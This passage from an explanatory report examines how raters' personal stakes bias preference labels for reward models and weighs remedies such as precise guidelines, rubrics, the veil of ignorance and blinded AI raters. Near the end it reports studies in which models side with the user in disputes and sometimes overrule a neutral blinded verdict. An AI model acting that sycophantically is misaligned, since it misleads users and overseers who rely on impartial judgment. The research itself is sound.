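| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
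| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The figures imply that raters labelling at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed about two-thirds of the time, so 74% agreement is weak.

The short definition did not help. Raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their personal views, which suggests that the first group also relied on their own opinions. A one-line definition of fairness, such as "giving people what they deserve", would probably not help either.

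For the bonus, a vague instruction might read:

> Choose the answer that proposes the fairer split.

A precise one might read:

> A fair split pays each worker in proportion to the units they finished, however long they worked. Choose the proposal closer to that split. If both are equally close, mark a tie. If the case does not say how many units each worker finished, mark "cannot judge". Apply this rule even if you would prefer another.

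The table shows which labels each instruction permits, with A's share first.

| Proposals compared | Vague instruction | Precise instruction |
|---|---|---|
| $720/$480 and $480/$720 | either | $480/$720 |
| $600/$600 and $720/$480 | either | $600/$600 |
| $600/$600 and $480/$720 | either | $480/$720 |
| $600/$600 and $480/$720, but 10 of B's 30 units failed inspection | either | depends on whether failed units count |

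In the last row, A should receive $480 if failed units count. If they don't, A should receive $600 for finishing 20 of the 40 good units. One fact that the instruction's writer did not foresee is enough to let the rater choose between readings again.

Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive instructions as a reason to act, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. If the guidelines need work, the developer can add a sentence about failed units. But if every rater is on A's side, they may all decide that failed units don't count, and there will be no disagreement to alert the developer to the gap in the guidelines.

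### Why agreement is a poor measure of bias

Under the earlier assumption, each rater given a vague instruction picks their own side's split 80% of the time. Two random raters then agree about half the time in a pool with equal numbers on each side, and 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time in a pool where everyone gains from the hours split. The one-sided pool looks more reliable, but it is the only one of the two whose bias would skew the reward model.

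Now suppose the precise instruction leads 95% of raters on both sides to choose the output split. Agreement rises to about 90% in either pool, but the evidence that bias has fallen is the smaller gap between the two sides. That gap was 60 percentage points under the vague instruction, when 80% of A's side and 20% of B's side chose the hours split, and it is zero under the precise one.

Röttger and colleagues measured agreement and gave nobody a stake, so their result doesn't show that guidelines reduce self-serving bias. They cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it. Precise instructions reduced cheating for money in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments, but the participants all knew what honesty required. Nobody seems to have measured whether a precise definition of fairness narrows the gap between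 raters with opposing stakes.

### Judging one rule at a time

DeepMind tried dividing a broad judgment into narrow ones when it trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 short rules, such as not making threatening statements (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). A rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. DeepMind trained one reward model to predict rule violations and others to predict preferences, then used them together to train Sparrow. When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

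A rater of the bonus proposals could likewise answer separate questions about whether a proposal bases the bonuses on output, explains its calculation and treats both workers respectfully. The developer, rather than the rater, would then decide how much each answer counts when combining them. Sparrow's raters still weighed the criteria themselves to some extent, since they also chose the best reply overall. They also sometimes disagreed about the rules, partly because some requirements were ambiguous.

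Sparrow's training also made some biases worse. Glaese and colleagues distinguish harms visible in a single reply from harms that appear only across many replies, and their rules addressed only single replies. A bias towards one side's idea of fair pay would appear only across many replies. Each recommendation to pay by hours might follow every rule, even if the chatbot never recommended anything else.

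Separate judgments can preserve most of what raters would have said in one overall judgment. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared recordings of speech on five dimensions and also gave an overall preference. The five judgments predicted the majority's overall choice about 92% of the time, and 83% of the time in a set of English–Spanish comparisons where raters agreed less. These results don't show that separate judgments reduce bias, however. If a rater's overall liking for an answer influences her judgment of each dimension, which psychologists call a halo effect, dividing the question won't remove that bias.

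Written criteria can also make judgments less accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. The researchers had deliberately produced the work at three levels of quality. The lawyers made some judgments by choosing between two outputs and others by scoring outputs on a detailed rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150 and took more than twice as long. Other rubrics might do better, and the study tested judgments of legal quality rather than fairness. Still, replacing "fairer" with a checklist may remove some of the raters' good judgment as well as their bias.

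### Stating the context before asking for a preference

Sometimes the prompt is ambiguous, rather than the criterion. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that raters may agree on only about 65% of ordinary comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts agreed on 71.4%, and their agreement beyond chance was lower for daily life than for law.

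Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is meant to hold in all circumstances. Most preference labels are non-basic, because another fact could reverse them. For example, the output split would look fairer if the firm had promised to pay by the unit, while the hours split would look fairer if the manager had asked A to stay late and promised extra pay. Pitis and colleagues therefore propose choosing a context first and then asking for a preference within it.

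They show that a reward model's error has two sources. Write Δ for the true difference in value between two answers and Δ̂ for the model's estimate of it. If *c* is the correct context and *ĉ* the one the model assumes, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ*c* − Δ̂*c*| + |Δ̂*c* − Δ̂*ĉ*|

where a letter after Δ or Δ̂ marks the context in which someone evaluates the difference. The term before the plus sign is the error that remains when the context is right, and the term after it is the cost of assuming the wrong context.

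Suppose the firm promised to pay by the unit, and the output split is truly better by 2. A model given this promise as context estimates 1.8, but a model told that the firm pays for effort estimates −1.8. The second model's total error is 3.8, of which 0.2 comes from imperfect prediction and 3.6 from the wrong context. A self-serving rater causes the larger, context error by filling in the context that suits her.

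Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples to test whether models use a stated context. In each example, changing the context reverses which of two answers is preferred. A reward model matched the labels 51% of the time without the context, which is close to guessing, and 87% of the time with it. A similar model trained on such examples reached 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset, with contexts designed to make the right answer clear, so the result shows that models can follow a stated context, but raters with a stake in the outcome might still interpret it in their own favor.

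### Limiting the reward model to named features

A developer can also accept that some labels are biased and restrict what a reward model can learn from them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by *b* points on average.

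A model trained on a general-purpose numerical summary of each application could work out the applicant's gender almost perfectly, even without a field that stated it. Isley and colleagues showed that the model's resulting bias in favour of men was

baseline bias + 2*bg*

where *g* is how much more likely the application looks to have come from a man when its names and pronouns are male instead of female. They estimated *g* at 0.912 and the baseline at −0.67, a slight bias against men. At *b* = 2.5 the formula gives 3.89 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would admit almost no women.

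They then restricted the model to 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience. Its bias stayed near zero, and the gender balance of the admitted group remained stable even with strongly biased labels.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) extended the method to chatbots. They used an AI model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours, of which they used 89. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores, and they estimated the weights from rankings that AI models produced.

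The researchers tested label bias with a chatbot that recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They reversed preference labels that went against the gender stereotype, with a probability they raised from 0 to 1. They trained ordinary neural reward models and rubric-based ones on the altered labels, then trained chatbots on example answers that each reward model selected. As the labels became more biased, chatbots trained with neural reward models made substantially more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with rubric-based models changed little. The same pattern appeared in film recommendations, which the chatbots had not seen in training.

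The comparison was slightly uneven because Gaebler and colleagues kept unaltered rankings from three other tasks in the data for the rubric-based models, but trained the neural models further on the job labels alone. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep the rubric's weights from shifting. The researchers also injected the bias themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a rubric would change how people with a stake in the outcome judge.

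The larger difficulty is that gender is irrelevant to the job recommendation, whereas hours and output are both legitimate grounds for dividing a bonus. The job rubric had an item for treating people differently by demographic group, but none that recorded which group benefited, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype. Suppose a bonus rubric has one item for dividing the money by hours and another for dividing it by output, with weights *w*ₕ and *w*ₒ. Each split scores 1 on its own item and 0 on the other. If the developer fits the weights to labels from the earlier 70/30 pool, *w*ₕ exceeds *w*ₒ by 0.49, the same gap as in an ordinary reward model, so the rubric does not reduce the bias. Removing those two items would remove the gap, but the rubric would then give no guidance on how to divide the money.

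Isley and colleagues acknowledge that bias can enter this way. If women do more public service, for example, labels biased against women can lower the weight on public service even though the model never sees gender. A rubric at least makes the weights visible. One of the chatbots' own rankings produced a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it, and the researchers could see the weight and correct it. A developer who saw a higher weight on hours than on output would know which weights to examine, but would still have to find out whether self-interest had caused the difference.

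### Whoever writes the rule may be biased too

A precise instruction may only move the self-serving choice from the raters to the person who writes it. A manager with high output may sincerely consider output the obvious measure. *The merit of meritocracy* similarly argues that merit-based rules may favour dominant groups because those groups tend to control how people are evaluated. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, without any new labels, moved chatbots across a political range comparable to that of existing models.

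A precise definition of fairness can bias labels more than a vague one. When the definition is vague, the raters' self-serving biases cancel out in a balanced pool. But if one biased person writes the instructions and defines fairness as pay in proportion to hours worked, that definition can bias every label in the same direction.

Röttger and colleagues reply that a written definition creates accountability, since people can read it and challenge it. Arguing with one sentence about units is easier than arguing with thousands of private judgments. But people can only challenge a rule they can see, and outsiders learned of the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used because a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Writing a definition can also bring disagreement into the open. Isley and colleagues developed their list of features by watching admissions committees and working with staff,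 and they suggest that this process can prompt useful debate about which factors should count. For pay, that debate would need people from both sides, or writers who don't know which side they will be on.

### Rules that conflict

Raters given a list that contains both "reward effort" and "reward results" are as free as they were with the word "fairer". Buyl and colleagues found that such conflicts were common when they measured raters' discretion. A developer can rank the rules, for instance by telling raters to follow output and use hours only to break ties. This removes the raters' choice between rules but is crude, because a proposal one dollar closer to the output split always wins, even if it pays very little for a much longer work week. Numerical weights allow compromises between the rules, but someone has to choose the weights.

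No list of guidelines will cover every case, and Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to have raters record the guideline they applied along with each label. Most datasets don't include this information. With it, a developer could check whether long-hours workers cite the effort rule more often than high-output workers do on the same cases. Raters might pick a guideline afterwards to justify their label, but a consistent difference between the two groups would still be worth investigating.

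Precise rules should leave fewer cases to labelers' judgment, but those cases may be the most contested ones, where the salary experiment suggested that a labeler's personal stake has the largest effect. A developer could therefore remove discretion from most of a dataset and still have seriously biased labels on the important cases.

### Legitimate disagreement about fairness

A fixed definition also hides disagreement that a developer may need to know about. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that most of the Norwegian students did not hold the ideal that corresponds to the output split. Under the precise instruction above, these students would have to label against their own view, and their near-perfect agreement would look like consensus.

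Röttger and colleagues accept this drawback and don't consider either kind of instruction better in general. A company applying its own pay policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying public opinion needs descriptive ones. Descriptive labelling is expensive, however, because a representative range of views may require dozens or hundreds of raters per item. One study of toxic language recruited 641 people to label 15 examples. Descriptive instructions also leave room for self-serving judgments, so the balance of the rater pool matters again.

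A developer can use both kinds in sequence, first asking a balanced pool which principle should govern bonuses and then telling raters to apply it. Or the developer can collect labels under each principle separately. A rater would say which proposal is better if pay should follow hours, and then which is better if pay should follow output. She could answer both questions accurately without giving up her own view, and her stake would have little influence on either answer. The developer would still have to decide which principle the assistant should use. When the manager's request doesn't specify one, the assistant could show both splits and ask what the firm had promised the two workers.

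## Instructions that hide or offset the rater's stake

A developer who defines fairness for raters may choose a definition that favours their own side. Other designs leave the definition open and try to keep the rater's stake from influencing how she interprets it, either by hiding the stake from her or by giving her a task that offsets it.

Under the model of reading choice, hiding a stake could work because it removes the rater's reason to stretch the criterion. If she chooses before learning whether she will be worker A or worker B, with an equal chance of each, the hours and output splits both give her an expected gain of zero, so she picks the reading she would have endorsed anyway. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance. In the version summarised in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, people choose principles for their society without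 knowing their own status, race, gender, abilities or education.

### Choosing a principle before knowing one's position

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, turned the thought experiment into a game with money at stake. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies, which mostly followed the same steps:

1. Each participant joined a group of four players, who harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. A larger harvest meant a larger bonus. Chance decided who got a dense field and who got a sparse one.
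2. The participant chose a principle for the assistant. It could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with dense fields.
3. Some participants knew their own field when they chose. The others, behind the veil, learned it only afterwards.
4. After the harvest, participants explained their choice. They then received a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round.

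The other three players were computer programs, though participants in every study but the fourth believed they were playing with people. The researchers paid every participant the full bonus in the end.

The odds ratios below compare participants behind the veil with those who knew their field. A value above 1 means people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
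|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | players moved a figure around in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | only the names "Principle A" and "Principle B" | no detectable effect |

The two largest studies give the most reliable estimates. If half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did too.

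Each principle favoured about half of the informed participants, so they resembled a balanced pool of raters. If they had all followed their own interest, the two principles would have received about equal support. Behind the veil, most people chose to help the worst-off. The veil can therefore reveal a preference that a balanced pool of interested raters would partly hide, as when opposing stakes reduced a 60% majority for the hours split to 54%.

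The last step of the game was a role swap. The most informative participants were those whose first choice had helped them but would help other players in the new round. In the second study, most informed participants changed their principle when their interest changed. Only 30% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that principle, as did 33% of those who had chosen the largest harvest. Behind the veil, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that choice, but only 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest did.

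Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to stand by a choice made behind the veil. But part of the difference probably comes from who was in each group. The informed participants in this comparison had chosen a principle they knew would help them, while those behind the veil had chosen one that happened to help them. The informed group therefore contained more people who had followed their own interest from the start, and these people would probably have switched even if the veil had no lasting effect on anyone. The second choice was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by standing by a principle. The researchers found no clear difference in the fourth and fifth studies.

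### Fairness or caution behind the veil

A person behind the veil may help the worst-off because it seems fair or because she fears being one of them. Weidinger and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for risk attitudes and at most 2.5% for political views. But participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just told an AI to help "the most disadvantaged" is likely to mention fairness, whatever her original motive.

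In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were programs, so nobody else could benefit from a fair assistant. Those behind the veil were still more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off. This makes caution harder to rule out as an explanation, because that principle protected participants if they drew a sparse field.

Caution would affect the bonus case too. Equal shares guarantee each worker $600, while the other two splits give someone behind the veil an even chance of $480 or $720. The veil removes a rater's reason to favour one side, but a cautious rater might still choose equal shares to avoid the risk of getting $480, and a developer could mistake this for a belief in equality.

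The fifth study suggests that the wording of the options matters. The veil had no detectable effect when participants saw the likely harvests on a chart but no description of the principles. The study had only 235 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the larger studies. Still, a rater who sees only "$720/$480" may think less about principles than one who reads "pay by hours worked".

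Participants also chose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues note that in earlier experiments by Frohlich and others, people behind a veil favoured a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then raises the total. They told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, that testing was still needed with other AI applications and in other cultures.

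Weidinger and colleagues tested how people choose a principle when their own money depends on it. They didn't ask which principle was fairer, so the results don't directly measure self-serving judgments of fairness. Participants also chose general principles instead of judging one case after another, so the method suits writing instructions better than everyday rating. A company could ask people to choose a bonus rule before drawing lots for the two workers' positions, and then have its raters apply the winning rule.

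### Listing the weaknesses of one's own side

A rater who already knows her stake can be asked to argue against it. Babcock and colleagues tried this in the motorcycle case. After reading the case, half of the pairs read a short text about disputants who overlook the weaknesses of their own side. It said that judges often award plaintiffs less than they expect and make defendants pay more than they expect. These students then listed the weaknesses in their own case.

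| Result | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Babcock and colleagues conclude that students who made a list showed no self-serving bias. That conclusion is a little too strong for 23 pairs, because the data are consistent with a remaining gap of up to about $17,000. Individual plaintiffs and defendants still disagreed, but the plaintiff no longer guessed higher in nearly every pair.

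A warning alone had no effect in the earlier experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein review, but that doesn't isolate the effect of listing weaknesses, because the text that came with the list was also a warning and told each side which way its guess was likely to be wrong. A plaintiff who wanted the reward for an accurate guess could have lowered her number without thinking of any weaknesses. A third group that read the text but made no list would have shown how much the listing contributed.

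This matters for fairness judgments because a rater has no award to aim for. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave half of their law students a list of this kind as a corrective prompt. It reduced bias in predictions of the award but not in judgments of a fair settlement. The result is discouraging, since this is the most relevant test of the method for preference labels.

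Stark and Milyavsky also measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. Students with a high need for closure showed more self-serving bias in both kinds of judgment. Raters like them might find an open-ended criterion uncomfortable and quickly settle on the first reading that comes to mind, though nobody has tested this with labels.

Results from lawyers and legal advisers are mixed. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of practising lawyers in which the prompt failed to reduce overconfidence about real cases. The study's researchers suspected that people resist correction more when they care more about the outcome. If so, correction would work better in ordinary rating work, where the stakes are mostly small. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, studied 166 participants acting as legal advisers. Those on the claimant's side expected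 awards 69% higher than those on the defendant's side. He tried warning them about the bias, asking them to consider the other side's perspective, and dialectical bootstrapping, in which people assume their first estimate was wrong, make a second and average the two. These measures reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Other simple appeals have mostly failed. According to Stark and Milyavsky, instructions to be fair and objective don't reduce such distortions. In Engel and Glöckner's experiment, even a €100 reward for an accurate prediction didn't reduce the bias. Loewenstein told Scientific American that writing an essay from the other side's point of view hadn't worked, but that listing the weaknesses in one's own case had "helped a bit".

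A rating platform could still cheaply try a version of the list in which the rater, before choosing, writes the best reason someone could have for calling each proposal fairer. Even a rater who works long hours would have to write the case for output. In the model of reading choice, this should raise *c*, because a convenient reading is harder to defend next to a good argument against it.

### The limits of pretending not to know

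Telling raters to imagine the veil would be easier still, for example with the instruction "Choose as if you did not know how many hours you work." *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reviews evidence that people are bad at ignoring what they know. For instance, someone who knows how an event turned out can't reliably say what they would have predicted beforehand. The difficulty remains even when researchers warn people about it or pay them to act as if they didn't know.

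Most of that evidence concerns knowledge of facts, but Thompson and Loewenstein's wage negotiators had a similar problem when they tried to judge fairness as a neutral third party would. A person can try to correct for a bias only if she knows its size and direction, and people who are sincerely biased usually think they have nothing to correct.

Keeping raters ignorant of their stake is more reliable but often impossible. Babcock and colleagues point out that a driver and a motorcyclist know which side they are on from the moment of the accident. A rating platform can hide only what a rater would learn from the case itself. If a dispute is between nurses and teachers, the platform can call them "profession X" and "profession Y" so that a nurse can't tell which proposal favours her colleagues. But a rater who works long hours knows that she does, and will still be able to recognise a principle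 that rewards them. Small details, such as a mention of night shifts, may also reveal which profession is which.

Role-swapped pairs instead draw attention to the stake. If a nurse chooses the hours split only when it favours the nurses, the platform shows her both answers and asks her for one rule that fits both cases. For preference labels, this is only a proposal. It would probably catch many people, judging by how many informed participants in the harvesting game changed their principle when their field changed. But a rater who notices the swap may stay consistent just to look fair, and the method doesn't address stakes that the platform can't swap.

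### Raters with nothing to gain

A developer can avoid these difficulties by recruiting raters who have no stake. Konow's experiment supports this approach better than any evidence supports asking raters to imagine they are neutral. In it, outsiders who received a fixed payment divided other people's earnings. The experiment tested self-serving judgments of fairness, though in divisions between people rather than in ratings of an AI system's outputs.

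Some of Konow's participants kept applying a fairness rule that suited them after they no longer had a stake in the outcome. A rater could do the same, so a developer should also avoid giving her a case about strangers' pay just after one that affects her own.

Weidinger and colleagues had two disinterested raters read each participant's explanation and record whether it mentioned fairness, equality or equitability. The raters did not know whether the participant had chosen behind the veil, so one who hoped that the veil would work could not bias the result. They agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.82 and 0.91 in the first three studies (1 means complete agreement). Some of that agreement must be due to the question, which was much narrower than "Which answer is fairer?"

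A person with no money at stake can still favor one side. Spamann cites studies that found political bias in how law clerks and students perceived legal arguments, although neither group stood to gain from the cases. On a question such as rent control, it may be hard to find anyone who neither rents nor owns a home. A developer can look for people whose interest is small or unclear, but has to check that they don't lean the same way for another reason.

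### Reasons, discussion and the rater's own standpoint

Some rating projects ask for a written reason with each label, partly to make raters think harder. The timing probably matters, because a reason written after the choice may only defend it. Participants in Wu's experiment gave reasons even for answers they hadn't chosen. A rater who has to write the reason first could still change her mind. Written justification has not been tested as a remedy for self-serving fairness labels. The closest tested method is the list of weaknesses, in which people give reasons against their own side.

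In a group discussion, the opposing argument is made by someone who believes it. In the salary experiment, the two sides' ideas of a fair salary were closer after bargaining than before, though bargaining over money isn't the same as discussing a label. Stark and Milyavsky note that negotiators also tend to think less of an offer simply because the other side made it, and raters might dismiss an argument for the same reason. Discussion can help only if both sides take part. Five long-hours workers who discuss the bonus may just hear more arguments for paying by the hour. Any group that ends in agreement has produced one independent judgment, even if the dataset records five labels.

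In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) first asked thirty crowd workers to describe how their gender, ethnicity and abilities had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for beauty products. After that, they marked the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity and wrote a short explanation. The researchers call this reflexive annotating, and they later interviewed five of the workers.

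Some workers did reconsider. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Others named things they tended to miss. But the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether reflection reduces bias. Arzberger and colleagues wanted to record how a rater's position shapes her judgment rather than remove its influence. The raters also gained nothing from either text being judged fair.

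The same exercise could backfire in a dispute where the rater has a stake. A rater who has just written about her long working week may be more inclined to see the bonus from A's side. Workers also didn't always write about fairness when asked to reflect. One responded to the beauty advertisement by writing that it made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin.

Reflexive annotating is also slow. Workers took 32 minutes on average, including the introduction, to judge two texts. They earned £9 an hour, so each text cost about £2.40. Some found the questions painful or intrusive, and a few wrote almost nothing. The full exercise would be impractical for tens of thousands of comparisons, but a developer might use it on a small sample to find out which questions affect raters personally.

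### AI raters and blinded copies

An AI rater earns no bonus and works no hours, but Christian and Mazor found a difficulty much like the human one in two models, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They first gave the models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions of each case named the person's race and gender, and one left them out. The researchers could therefore compare each decision with the one the same model made without that information, which nobody can do with a person.

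The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their answers in real ignorance. Differences are in logits (natural logarithms of the odds), so a difference of 1 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
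| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but individual answers moved further from what the models would have decided without the information. Asking the models to imagine not knowing it had the worst effect.

A second test is closer to the bonus dispute. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two parties over matters such as dirty dishes, inheritances and overhanging trees. The model read both sides' accounts and had to side with either the user or the other party. The researchers swapped the roles completely by switching which account belonged to the user. Making an account the user's own raised GPT-4.1's support for it by an average of 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds by more than 10,000. For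 Qwen, the increase was 16.10 logits. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party instead.

The remedy removed the information instead of asking the model to disregard it. In the disputes, a fresh copy of the model read about "Person D" and "Person Q", with no sign of which was the user. The original model then received this blinded copy's verdict and gave a final answer. This brought its answers much closer to the blinded copy's, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

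Christian and Mazor describe models that overruled the copy in the user's favour as "knowingly" sycophantic. The percentages don't establish this, since the user's identity could affect the final answer without anything like a decision to flatter. A developer collecting labels can avoid the question by recording the blinded copy's verdict directly. The developer should also do the blinding, because the models often left gendered pronouns in the requests they wrote to their copies and rarely consulted a copy about the disputes.

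Both models are old, and they had to answer in a single word, so newer systems that reason before answering may do better. More importantly, blinding removes only a bias that depends on the hidden fact. An AI rater that learned from long-hours workers to favour pay by hours will favour it for Person D as much as for Person Q. Replacing human raters with such a model would preserve their bias and make it harder to trace. Blinded AI raters seem most useful when the user is a party to the dispute, as when worker A asks about her own bonus. Christian and Mazor tested them on race, gender and siding with the user, but not on labels shaped by a rater's own stake.

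### Giving suspect labels less weight

If the labels already exist, a developer can make the doubtful ones count for less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes doing this through the rationality parameter, a number in the reward model's formula for how reliably a choice reflects the rater's real preference. An example with simple weights shows why it is hard to choose how much less these labels should count. Suppose 1,000 labels come from the pool in which 70% of raters gain from the hours split and everyone picks their own side's split 80% of the time. The hours split wins 620 labels, 560 of them from people it benefits, and the output split wins 380, 240 of them from people it benefits. Discarding every label that favours the rater's own side leaves 60 for hours and 140 for output, so the output split now wins. Giving those labels a quarter of the normal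 weight produces an exact tie, but only because these raters pick their own side four times as often as the other. The developer would need a role swap to learn that figure, and a rater who works long hours and sincerely believes in pay by hours would lose three-quarters of her influence.

### Losing the people who know the harm

Most of these designs give less say to people with a stake, who often know things that others don't. One of Arzberger and colleagues' participants wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. Another admitted difficulty relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities. A pool of such raters could be impartial about a workplace rule and still fail to notice whom it harms. Because their labels would agree, the mistake would not show up in the data.

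Philosophers have made a related objection to Rawls, that the veil of ignorance can lead people to ignore too much of the real world. *Unit 5*, an Oklahoma State University teaching text on justice, accepts this objection but defends the veil as a check on the way personal concerns distort thinking about justice. Someone who has never worked a 60-hour week can sincerely imagine being worker A and still underestimate how hard the week was for her.

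A developer can keep some of this knowledge by having people with a stake supply information but not ratings, much as witnesses testify but don't decide the case. Suppose A spent ten of her 60 hours repairing units that other people had finished badly. Long-hours workers would think to ask about that, but an uninvolved rater probably wouldn't. The developer could have people on both sides write down what each proposal would mean for them and what it leaves out, and give these notes to raters with no stake. The notes would be partisan, but each side could correct the other's omissions, and the rater could see whose interest each note served.

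This arrangement is untested for preference labels, and it would work better for facts than for experiences that are hard to put into words. It also assumes the developer wants raters to find the best answer. If raters are supposed to represent the people the system affects, as in Coyne's authority model, removing those with a stake takes away their vote as well as their knowledge. The developer then has to keep them in the pool and make sure one side doesn't outnumber the other just because it was easier to recruit.
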